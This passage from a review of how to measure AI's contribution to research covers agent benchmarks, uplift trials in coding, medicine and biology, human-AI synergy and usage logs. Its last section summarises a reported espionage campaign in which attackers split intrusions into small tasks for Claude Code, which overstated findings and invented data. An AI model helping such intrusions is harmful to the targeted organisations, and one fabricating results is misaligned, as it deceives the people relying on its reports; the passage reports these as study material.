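Tests of AI research also differ in where the agent's work begins. Kirgis and colleagues list many of these tests, including RExBench, in which agents try to extend published AI work, and ResearchGym, in which they try to develop new methods for problems from recent papers.

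| Test | What people supplied | What the AI system chose |
|---|---|---|
| RExBench | Hypotheses and instructions | How to implement them |
| ResearchGym | Problems, data, existing methods and test code | A new method |
| Shadow evaluations | Research question, context and review criteria | Hypotheses, data, measures and experiments |
| Si and colleagues' experiments | Topic, type of method and proposal template | The idea and the plan for testing it |

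A system could do well on the first two tests and badly on the third, as the shadow evaluations suggest current agents might. None of the four tests requires an AI system to choose a field or decide that a topic is worth studying. King thinks people are still better at recognising which questions are important rather than merely tractable.

The best-known demonstrations used peer review as their test. The AI Scientist-v2, from Sakana AI, generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper, without the human-written code templates its predecessor used. Its developers submitted three of its papers for blind review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a leading language-research conference the same year, though people were involved in preparing the manuscript and answering the reviewers.

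An acceptance is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers a system wrote and who chose which to submit. If each paper had a 10% chance and the developers submitted twenty, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 88%. Reviewing is also partly random. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer who selects the best outputs is also doing what Si did by hand in the 2024 study, and that selection contributes to the result.

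*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds them strong at searching the literature, drafting and coding, but much weaker at validating results and rejecting weak directions. It classes The AI Scientist and its successor as systems whose work people still have to verify, because even after a long chain of automated steps, someone must decide whether the result is sound.

The 2025 Agents4Science conference, which invited papers with AI systems as their main authors, tried to record the division of work directly. Authors used a checklist to grade the AI's part in developing the hypothesis, in designing and carrying out the experiments, in analysing the data and in writing, on a scale from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI. Separate grades are more informative than a single percentage for the whole paper, but the second item combines designing an experiment with running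 it, and the shadow evaluations found that agents did one of these badly and the other well. The grades were also self-reported, and a hypothesis that an AI system developed may still answer a question that a person gave it.

### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) conclude from results like these, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that there is "a growing chasm" between how well AI systems do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The way models are trained is a plausible reason to expect such a gap. As Newsroom America explains, much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This method is harder to apply when success is ill defined or slow to appear, as it is when someone chooses a new research direction.

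Ten days later, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published the update described earlier. They reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which fits the claim of a gap. But by Faisal's account, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 borderline above its bar for designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

The gap between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks can grow even while models improve at open-ended tasks. Suppose success rises from 40% to 80% on checkable tasks and from 5% to 15% on open-ended ones. The gap widens from 35 percentage points to 65, but open-ended success triples while checkable success doubles. Whether the gap is growing therefore depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for the two kinds of task. METR's time horizon requires a clear pass or fail, which open-ended work often lacks.

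The evidence so far makes it fairly clear that open-ended work lags behind, but is too thin to show whether it is falling further behind. The shadow evaluations tested models from one period, so they show that a gap existed in mid-2026 but not that it was growing. The improvement that Faisal reports concerns a single kind of task, designing evaluations, and is based on the judgement of METR's staff.

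Whether AI systems can do open-ended research matters for forecasts of AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, point out that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. For example, if AI speeds up half of a project's work a hundredfold and the other half takes as long as before, the project still takes just over half its original time. They accept that it is unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research, since some improvements, such as making a model more efficient, are easy to check.

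A more direct test would give an older and a newer model the same unpublished question and have reviewers grade both papers without knowing which model wrote each one. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models, but each round will need new questions once the earlier papers are public, and some questions will be harder than others. Running both models on every question would distinguish an improvement in the models from a change in difficulty.

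## Trials with people: AI assistance and human-AI teams

The agents in the shadow evaluations worked alone for days. Many people instead use an AI system by asking it questions, reading its replies and deciding what to try next. Researchers usually measure what the system adds to such work with a randomised trial. They randomly assign people or tasks to a condition with AI access or one without it, and compare the results. Random assignment keeps them from mistaking the ability of people who like using AI for an effect of the AI.

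*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for stating what a trial found. The claim should name the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the outcome, what the AI was compared with, and the period. For example, among 200 chemistry students, an hour with a certain model might raise the average score on ten exam questions by 12 points compared with an hour of internet search. That result would not support a claim about professional chemists, or about students who have to design an experiment.

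The "task" in this template already includes most of the formulation. Whoever wrote the exam questions chose what to ask, supplied the relevant quantities and decided which answers are right. The trial therefore estimates how much AI access helps these students with the remaining work. If the experimenters had given the students only a goal, the uplift would have included any help with planning, and could have been larger or smaller.

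### What participants tell the AI

Even when the task is fixed, participants have to explain it to the AI system. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the errors that arise at this step in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten detailed scenarios about a patient at home. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and to decide how urgently to seek care. Some participants used one of three language models from 2024, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

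| Who named a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Model, given the doctors' full text | 94.9% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

People without a model were better at naming conditions than people with one, and about as good at judging urgency. The models would have scored nearly perfectly on a benchmark of naming conditions, but in the trial, access to them made people worse at it.

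The drop from the first row to the second comes largely from how participants posed the question. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, although the participant had the scenario to hand. The missing symptoms came up later in only seven of those 16. The models also misread some messages. The drop from the second row to the third is at least as large and has a different cause. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking out the correct ones. A poor result in an assistance trial can therefore come from how people ask or from how they choose among the replies, and researchers can tell which only by reading the transcripts.

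Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with users simulated by a language model. The simulated users did better than the real participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly related. This is a reason to be cautious about tests that use simulated users, such as the earlier one on vague software requests.

Researchers can separate the effect of better prompts from the effect of a better model by running the same prompts on different models. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment that gave people models of different quality and then ran their prompts on the other models. Suppose people score 50 with an old model and 70 with a new one, and the old group's prompts score 60 when run on the new model. Then the better model accounts for 10 points and the change in people's prompts accounts for the other 10. Someone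 who compared only the two groups would credit all 20 points to the model.

### Developers who set their own tasks

In 2025, METR ran a trial in which the participants wrote the tasks themselves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing faults and adding features. Only then did a random draw decide, job by job, whether they could use AI tools. Most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial estimated

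S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

S was +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%), so the jobs took longer with AI allowed. The programmers had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. The tools and the estimate are long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to distrust people's own reports of how much AI helps them.

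Becker and colleagues fixed the jobs in advance because AI can inflate other measures of output. A programmer with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into three, so counting lines or changes would show a gain where none exists. But fixing them also excluded formulation from the measurement. Before they could use AI, the programmers had decided what was worth doing, described it, and broken up anything that would take more than two hours. If AI would have led them to choose a better or worse feature to build, the 19% would not reflect it.

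The job descriptions were complete enough for the programmers who wrote them, but they left out part of the formulation that the AI needed. The programmers reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, and it slowed them down more on the jobs they knew best. This resembles METR's finding that models perform more like outside contractors than like maintainers, although Becker and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any single explanation.

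Programmers' growing reliance on AI made its effect hard to measure in a second trial, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) reports on 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. For the ten programmers who had taken part before, allowing AI reduced the time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. One programmer avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

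Holding jobs back can have a large effect on the result. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that each take four hours without AI. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to one hour each. Over all ten, AI reduces the time from 40 hours to 25, a saving of 37.5%. If the programmer holds back four of the five jobs where AI helps, the remaining six take 24 hours without AI and 21 with it, so the measured saving is only 12.5%. This bias arises even if the random draw works perfectly, because the programmer chooses the tasks before the draw.

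Some programmers also told METR that they now attempted different kinds of work, leaning towards what AI does well. Access to AI has therefore changed which problems they choose to work on, and comparing completion times on a fixed list of tasks cannot show whether the new choice is better. METR is considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop participants from withholding tasks but would mean that the experimenters formulate the problems. It could also randomly assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Programmers could then choose their work after being assigned, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need some way to compare the value of different work.

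### Biology trials with novices

Developers and governments want to know whether AI could help an untrained person do dangerous biology, and several trials have tested novices. The experimenters formulated more of the problem in some trials than in others, so the results are easy to misread when compared.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices predefined questions and computer exercises from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only internet access, while others also had several language models. AI access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, which raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI scored higher on seven of the eight collections.

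In the exception, the experimenters gave participants the key scientific paper, and those without AI scored 0.58, compared with 0.53 for those with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper changed the exercise from finding the right source to interpreting it. If so, part of AI's value in the other exercises came from finding the relevant knowledge. But this is only one exercise, and the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions.

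The models alone often outscored the novices using them. On one collection, the best model scored 0.49 and the assisted novices 0.25. The AI's measured contribution in this trial was therefore mainly to answer questions that experts had already written, and the novices' scores often did not reflect the full benefit. The assisted novices did beat the best model on one general exam, 0.28 to 0.21, but a few participants had found the exam's questions online.

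In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices do practical work in a laboratory for eight weeks. All had internet access, and 77 could also use language models. The experimenters had divided the work into five tasks and set a test of success for each, but participants had to find their own methods. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, so AI may have helped them plan and get started more than it helped them finish.

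The trial could not rule out a substantial effect of AI on completion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were near 6%. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models, but is compatible with a modest effect or none.

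*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in how much planning they left to participants, so the contrast cannot be attributed to hands-on skill alone. The review adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Hong and colleagues could check this on only one task, where they found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI assistance, but all their participants were near-beginners.

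Only one of these trials measured help with planning directly. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans on paper for misuse scenarios in four fields, one of them biology. One group used a model from the start. A second group planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second, and a third planned without it and then stopped. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The design separates the model's effect on making a plan from its effect on improving one. In at least one field, both effects were statistically significant but in opposite directions, a difference that a single figure for "planning uplift" would have hidden.

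Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology. A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale for both new and revised plans, so a model that helped greatly with only one would not have met the standard. The estimate for revision is also flawed because no group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement on the second day includes whatever people would have gained from another day's work.

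Small trials provide even less evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared novices who used the developer's new model for a planning exercise with novices who used another model, Kimi K3. It found no statistically significant difference and concluded that neither model offers material uplift. But a comparison between two models can at best show that one helps more than the other, not how much either adds to an internet search.

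### Whether a team beats its better member

An assistance trial compares people who have AI with people who do not, and usually leaves out the AI working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards that such trials can confuse. A team shows augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than either the person or the AI alone. Zhang's novices mostly showed augmentation without synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of many experiments also found no synergy on average, with teams doing worse than the better of the two partners.

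Much of that research gave people an AI suggestion, sometimes with an explanation, and asked them to make a decision. The person and the AI answered the same ready-made question, so the person could contribute only by knowing when to overrule the AI. The average is weak evidence about how teams perform when one partner formulates the problem and the other solves it.

Newer work finds that conversation makes a difference. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone, then others with one of two older models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Adjusted for question difficulty, people's accuracy rose by 16 percentage points when they worked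 with Llama and by 24 when they worked with GPT-4o. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, although under the older definition gains over people working alone are augmentation. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, which meets the stricter standard for synergy.

Their statistical model gives each person two abilities. In simplified form, the log-odds of a correct answer are

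θᵢ − dⱼ when person i works alone on question j, and κᵢ − dⱼ when the same person works with AI,

where dⱼ is the difficulty of the question. If working with AI required only the skills of working alone, θ and κ would rank people in the same order. The estimated correlation between them was 0.34, which would leave 88% of the variation in κ unexplained by θ. Among people who had answered more questions alone, which allows a better estimate of θ, the correlation was 0.64, which leaves 59%. The size of the separation is therefore uncertain, but a model with two abilities predicted new answers clearly better than a model with one.

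Riedl and Weidmann also looked for what made people good at working with AI. They used language models to rate each participant's prompts for signs of perspective-taking, such as allowing for what the AI did and did not know. People whose prompts showed more perspective-taking got better replies, and the same person got better replies on the questions where their prompts showed more of it. Their ability to solve problems alone had no such relation to reply quality. This is some of the best evidence that explaining a problem to an AI system is a different skill from solving it. It does not prove that perspective-taking causes the better replies, because a prompt that includes the right details will get a better reply whatever its writer was thinking. The participants were also explaining problems that someone else had formulated, since every question came with its answer options.

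The same analysis gave a very different result for an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw AI advice but could not reply to it. People benefited where the advice was right, but on every question where it was wrong, they did worse than people working alone. This may partly explain why the earlier meta-analysis found so little synergy.

The gap between the two models was also smaller when a person was involved. GPT-4o was 32 points more accurate than Llama alone, but only about six points more accurate with a person. Solo scores would therefore have badly exaggerated the difference to these users. Findings like this support Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson's proposal, summarised in *UpBench* (2025), to replace tests of AI systems alone with "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) also argues for this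 change and says that the practical difficulties are real but can be overcome.

Centaur evaluations, which score a person and a model as a team, would measure something that many users care about more than autonomy. But the team's score is no easier to divide between the person and the model than any other joint result. A team might score well because the person posed the problem skilfully or because the model coped with a bad description, and the score would also change with different people. Evaluators would have to report who the partners were and who defined the task, as well as the team's score.

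A small trial shows how hard it is to do this on real research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had five people try to reproduce the computations in 20 papers, with and without an AI agent. With the agent, they finished sooner and recovered from obstacles more often. But the five were also co-authors of the study. There was also no known right answer to check their reproductions against, so the trial measured their progress and not whether their work was correct.

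### A trial that separates formulating from solving

None of these trials varies the formulator and the solver independently. A factorial trial would pair human and AI formulators with human and AI solvers in every combination, as in the imaginary laboratory. Si, Hashimoto and Yang ran half of this design when they gave human and AI research ideas to human researchers. The other half would give both kinds of idea to an AI system.

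In one possible trial, people with real questions each describe what they want in a short message and privately record how they will judge the result. For each request, one person and one AI system separately fill in the same form, stating the question and its limits, the data and notation, the subtasks and a test of success. Each formulation then goes to a human solver and an AI solver, with no indication of who wrote it. No human solver sees the same request twice. Solvers may depart from the form but must log each change, because a solver who repairs a bad question is doing part of the formulation. Finally, the requester judges the four results in random order against the criteria they recorded.

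How many requests would this take? The answer depends on the smallest interaction effect that would change a decision. In the imaginary laboratory, the AI system would have succeeded 55% of the time at both jobs together if there had been no interaction. Suppose the managers would hand over both jobs as long as the rate was at least 40%. Then an interaction smaller than 0.15 would not change their minds, and the trial should be large enough to detect one of that size. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of attempts per combination is about

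n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²,

where δ is the smallest interaction of interest and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four success rates p. V is at most 1, so 7.85/δ² is enough whatever the rates turn out to be.

| Smallest interaction of interest | Attempts per combination | Total attempts | Total at a 0.5% significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 88 | 352 | 592 |
| 0.15 | 349 | 1,396 | 2,368 |
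| 0.10 | 785 | 3,140 | 5,328 |

An ordinary comparison of two groups would need only about 350 attempts in total to detect a difference of 0.15, a quarter as many. The last column uses the 0.5% level because *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it for new claims about AI's effects. The paper also recommends planning for interactions in advance, but few of the trials above were large enough to test for them.

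These totals assume that every attempt concerns a different request. In the design above, each request produces four results, and comparing them removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty between requests. If results on the same request have a correlation of 0.4, detecting an interaction of 0.15 takes about 7.85 × (1 − 0.4)/0.15², or 210 requests and 840 attempts. The trial would also need many different people in each role, because with only three human formulators it would mostly measure how good those three were.

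Human solvers would make half of the 840 attempts. Their work would take 840 paid hours if each attempt took two hours, like the jobs in METR's first trial, and more than 43,000 if each took 103 hours, like the projects in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study. A trial of this size is realistic for short jobs, but in those someone has usually already done most of the formulating. For longer projects, researchers would have to either accept detecting only large interactions or use graded scores. Hong and colleagues learned more from counting the steps people completed than from counting who finished.

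### Objections to the design

One objection is that a written form loses tacit knowledge, the things people know but do not write down. METR's programmers knew much more about their jobs than the descriptions contained, and someone who formulates a problem and then solves it keeps that knowledge. Losing it could bias the result as well as lower the scores. Suppose one person both formulates and solves the problem in the all-human combination, and one continuous AI session does both in the all-AI combination, while the mixed combinations rely on the form. If the handover lowers both mixed success rates by 0.10, the interaction shifts by +0.20, which is more than the effect the trial was designed to detect.

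The remedy is to require a handover in all four combinations, including from one person to another and from one AI session to a fresh one. Any loss from the handover then affects every combination. If the loss is greater in some combinations than in others, it will still affect the interaction, but so would a handover in practice. A further group of people who do both jobs themselves would show how much is lost by using the form. Another version could let solvers ask the formulator a few questions, which is closer to how colleagues work. The trial would then measure formulation through conversation, and the researchers would need to keep the questions, since a good question may improve the formulation as much as anything on the form.

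Blinding is also difficult because people know whether they are using AI and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, there is no placebo for a language model. Those who expect AI to help may try harder with it or give up sooner without it. People in the group without AI may use it anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such studies, warns that they can turn to commercial tools after hours and that search engines increasingly include AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools in the laboratory, but four of the 76 people in their internet group still reported using AI tools elsewhere.

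The factorial design avoids part of this problem, because human solvers work without AI in both of their combinations and don't need to know who wrote the form. Judges are harder to blind, since they may recognise AI output by its style. Researchers can rewrite all the results in one style, as Si and colleagues did with their proposals. Researchers can also ask the judges to guess the source of each result, then report how often the guesses were right.

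*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Drawing on a pilot laboratory trial with volunteers, it concludes that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do, rather than for statistical power. This argument is strongest for small trials, where a significance test is likely to be uninformative anyway. Descriptions can also explain results, as when Bean and colleagues' transcripts explained a failure that the scores had revealed. But for their decision, the managers in the example need to know whether automating both jobs would succeed 55% of the time or 25%, and a description of a few sessions can't provide that number.

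## What logs of real use show

Few laboratories could pay for a trial of that size, but many records of ordinary work with AI systems already exist. A transcript contains the messages between a person and a system, and often the system's actions, such as the files it changed, so it is good evidence of who did a given step. The finished product is much weaker evidence because it mainly reflects who carried out the work. For example, *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real sessions with coding agents, labels each change to the code as human or AI. In most sessions the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it, but neither result shows who decided what the program should do.

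### Tracing requirements to their source

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a method for finding those decisions in the conversation. Language models carry out its four steps.

1. Split each message into small actions, such as a request or a suggestion. Label each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither, and list the outcomes that the conversation aims to produce.
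2. Break each outcome into requirements, which are conditions that the product either meets or fails. Record which action created, revised or deleted each one.
3. Find earlier actions that influenced each requirement. Direct influence means working on the requirement itself. Indirect influence means supplying context that led to it, such as a draft that makes the reader notice something missing.
4. Score each influence from 1 to 5, with at most 3 for indirect influence and 5 for creating the requirement, and add up the scores.

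The score of participant p in role ρ for requirement r is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r),

where the sum runs over p's actions in that role and I is the influence of action a.

Suppose a transport officer asks a model whether the number 12 bus has become less reliable. The model proposes counting a bus as late if it runs more than five minutes behind the timetable, and asks which years to compare. The officer chooses 2023 and 2025 and asks the model to leave out the weeks when a bridge was closed. The model says the comparison must use weekdays only, because the weekend timetable has changed, and produces a chart. After seeing the chart, the officer asks to see the morning rush hour separately. These steps might be scored as follows.

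| Requirement | Created by | Influenced by | Officer's shaping score | Model's shaping score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Late" means over five minutes | Model | Officer's broad question | 2 | 5 |
| Compare 2023 with 2025 | Officer | Model's question | 5 | 2 |
| Leave out the bridge closure | Officer | Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Use weekdays only | Model | Officer's broad question | 1 | 5 |
| Show the rush hour separately | Officer | Model's chart | 5 | 0 |
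| Total | | | 18 | 12 |

The model did 40% of the shaping and nearly all of the execution. Its chart prompted the last requirement, but drawing a chart is execution, so the points for it count toward the model's execution score. Counting the chart as shaping, at 3 points, would raise the model's share of the shaping to 45%.

The 40% figure counts all five requirements equally. Leaving out the bridge closure might reverse the answer, while the rush-hour request only adds a second chart. The figure also excludes choices nobody mentioned. Suppose the model's code drops cancelled buses because they have no arrival time. If cancellations rose in 2025, the service would look more reliable than it was. CoTrace would miss this choice because it extracts only requirements that someone stated or adopted in the conversation.

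### What CoTrace found

Kim and colleagues applied the method to 638 public conversations from five chat services, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the type of task, models did 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping and 96% to 99% of the execution. They rarely set the overall aim, but they created about 33% of the individual requirements in writing tasks, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. Many of these requirements were technical constraints and correctness checks, so models contributed a good part of the formulation, including some of the criteria for success.

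One of the researchers checked a sample of the results by hand and accepted 97% of the goals, 92% of the requirements and 95% of the influence labels. These percentages cover only items that CoTrace had extracted, so they do not show how many it missed. The share of requirements traced to the AI assistant also depended on the judge. It was 37% with GPT-5.2, the main judge, and 77% with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with GPT-5.2 far more closely than Llama did. The main findings held when the researchers randomly corrupted 30% of the labels, but a judge that consistently favours one side could distort them more.

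The assistant's share of requirements also depends on how people and systems communicate. In simulations with the same models and tasks, assistants created 24.5% of requirements when they could act without comment, and 42.9% when they had to send a message before using a tool. When the simulated users gave only vague hints, the assistants' share rose from 31% to 70%. A high share can therefore mean the user left a lot unsaid. It also doesn't indicate better work, since the number of requirements had almost no correlation with output quality.

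Kim and colleagues also showed the breakdown to ten people who had each planned a day trip with a chatbot. The participants rated each side's contribution from 1 to 5 before and after seeing it. Their ratings of their own part in execution fell by 1.8 points on average, and their ratings of the chatbot's part rose by 0.5. Ratings of the chatbot's part in shaping the goal changed by an average of 1.6 points, but some rose and others fell, for a net fall of 0.4. The survey gave "determining where to go" as an example of execution, although choosing the stops also determines much of what the plan is. The results are only suggestive evidence that users misjudge their own part, because there were just ten participants and they may have adjusted their ratings to match the numbers they saw. One participant objected that the tool missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items" that the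 chatbot had offered.

### Long runs and few interruptions

AI companies can study far more conversations than this, usually in less detail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Run length is also a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous.

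New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems. The experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks.

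The interruption rate combines how often the agent needs correcting with how often the operator notices and steps in. The rate is 5% if the agent needs correcting in 10% of turns and the operator catches half of the problems, or if it needs correcting in 5% of turns and the operator catches them all. A more precise request can also halve the number of problems with the same model. Few interruptions may therefore mean a capable model, a well-posed task or an inattentive operator. Inattention is plausible even at an AI company, since Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that reading all of their agents' output would take non-technical employees half the working week.

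Evaluators could separate the three explanations with a few more measurements. Running the same requests on an older model would show how much depends on the model, and running vaguer versions on the same model would show how much depends on the request. Checking finished work for errors the operator let through would measure attention. Anthropic has part of this evidence for its own staff. Between August and December 2025, success on their hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If staff had merely stopped paying attention, success would probably not have risen, but either better models or better requests could explain the change. The success figure also depends on Claude's judgment of which sessions succeeded.

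The reasons for stopping reveal more about formulation than the number of stops does. When Claude Code stopped itself, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 12% to ask for missing passwords or access. The first two return part of the formulation to the person, while the third only removes an obstacle. People interrupted most often to supply technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions) and rarely to change the requirements (5%).

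Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, measures delegation more broadly. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that the share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) rated the AI's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of work. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products but a single prompt in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points when both ran on Sonnet models, so a rise in measured autonomy may only reflect people moving to a different product.

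### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to separating formulation from solving. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and assigned each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as done. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

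A single figure for planning and execution decisions combined would depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. Suppose a session has 4 planning decisions and 16 execution decisions, and the person makes the average share of each. The person then makes 6 of the 20, or 30%. If the classifier instead divides the same execution work into 96 smaller decisions, the person's share falls to 22%. Reporting planning and execution separately avoids most of this problem.

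The study also links long runs to good formulation. Claude took about five actions per prompt from people the classifier rated as novices at the task, and about twelve per prompt from those it rated as experts. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or above. So people who understood the problem better got more independent work out of the same tool, which suggests that autonomy isn't a property of the model alone. The comparison is partly circular, though, because the classifier judged expertise from how precisely people framed their requests and from who corrected whom, and a session that is going well may make its user look more expert.

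*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring directions for research, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Proposing a direction is part of framing, so AI systems take part in the earliest stage of some research. But a proposal in the logs may have had no effect, because a scientist can reject it without typing anything.

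How often researchers use AI for a task is also a poor guide to the task's importance, because one suggestion that changes the research question could matter more than hundreds of sessions spent making charts. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), researchers were analysing data in 33.7% of their sessions with Claude and 48.1% of those with Claude Code, but the scientists surveyed ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

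### An espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations. It confirmed that a handful of the attempts had succeeded, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI performed 80% to 90% of the campaign and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points for each target.

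Such an operation can be almost entirely automated by share of actions, yet people can direct it throughout. Suppose the AI takes 5,000 actions against one target and people make five decisions. The AI then accounts for 99.9% of the steps. But if the five decisions are whom to attack and whether to proceed at each stage, people made every choice about the operation's purpose and limits.

Anthropic's summary applies the estimate of 80% to 90% to the campaign, but its full report applies it to "tactical work", which excludes choosing the targets and building the software that ran Claude. People did both. In the summary, the attackers broke the attacks into small tasks, while in the full report, their software used Claude to do this. Claude may have split up the attacks within a scheme that people designed, in which case both deserve some credit.

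Counting decisions can overstate the human contribution, because people who approve nearly everything contribute little by approving. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. Anthropic gives no figure for how often operators refused. It reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. That checking may have taken far longer than the approvals, and Anthropic may not have been able to see much of it.

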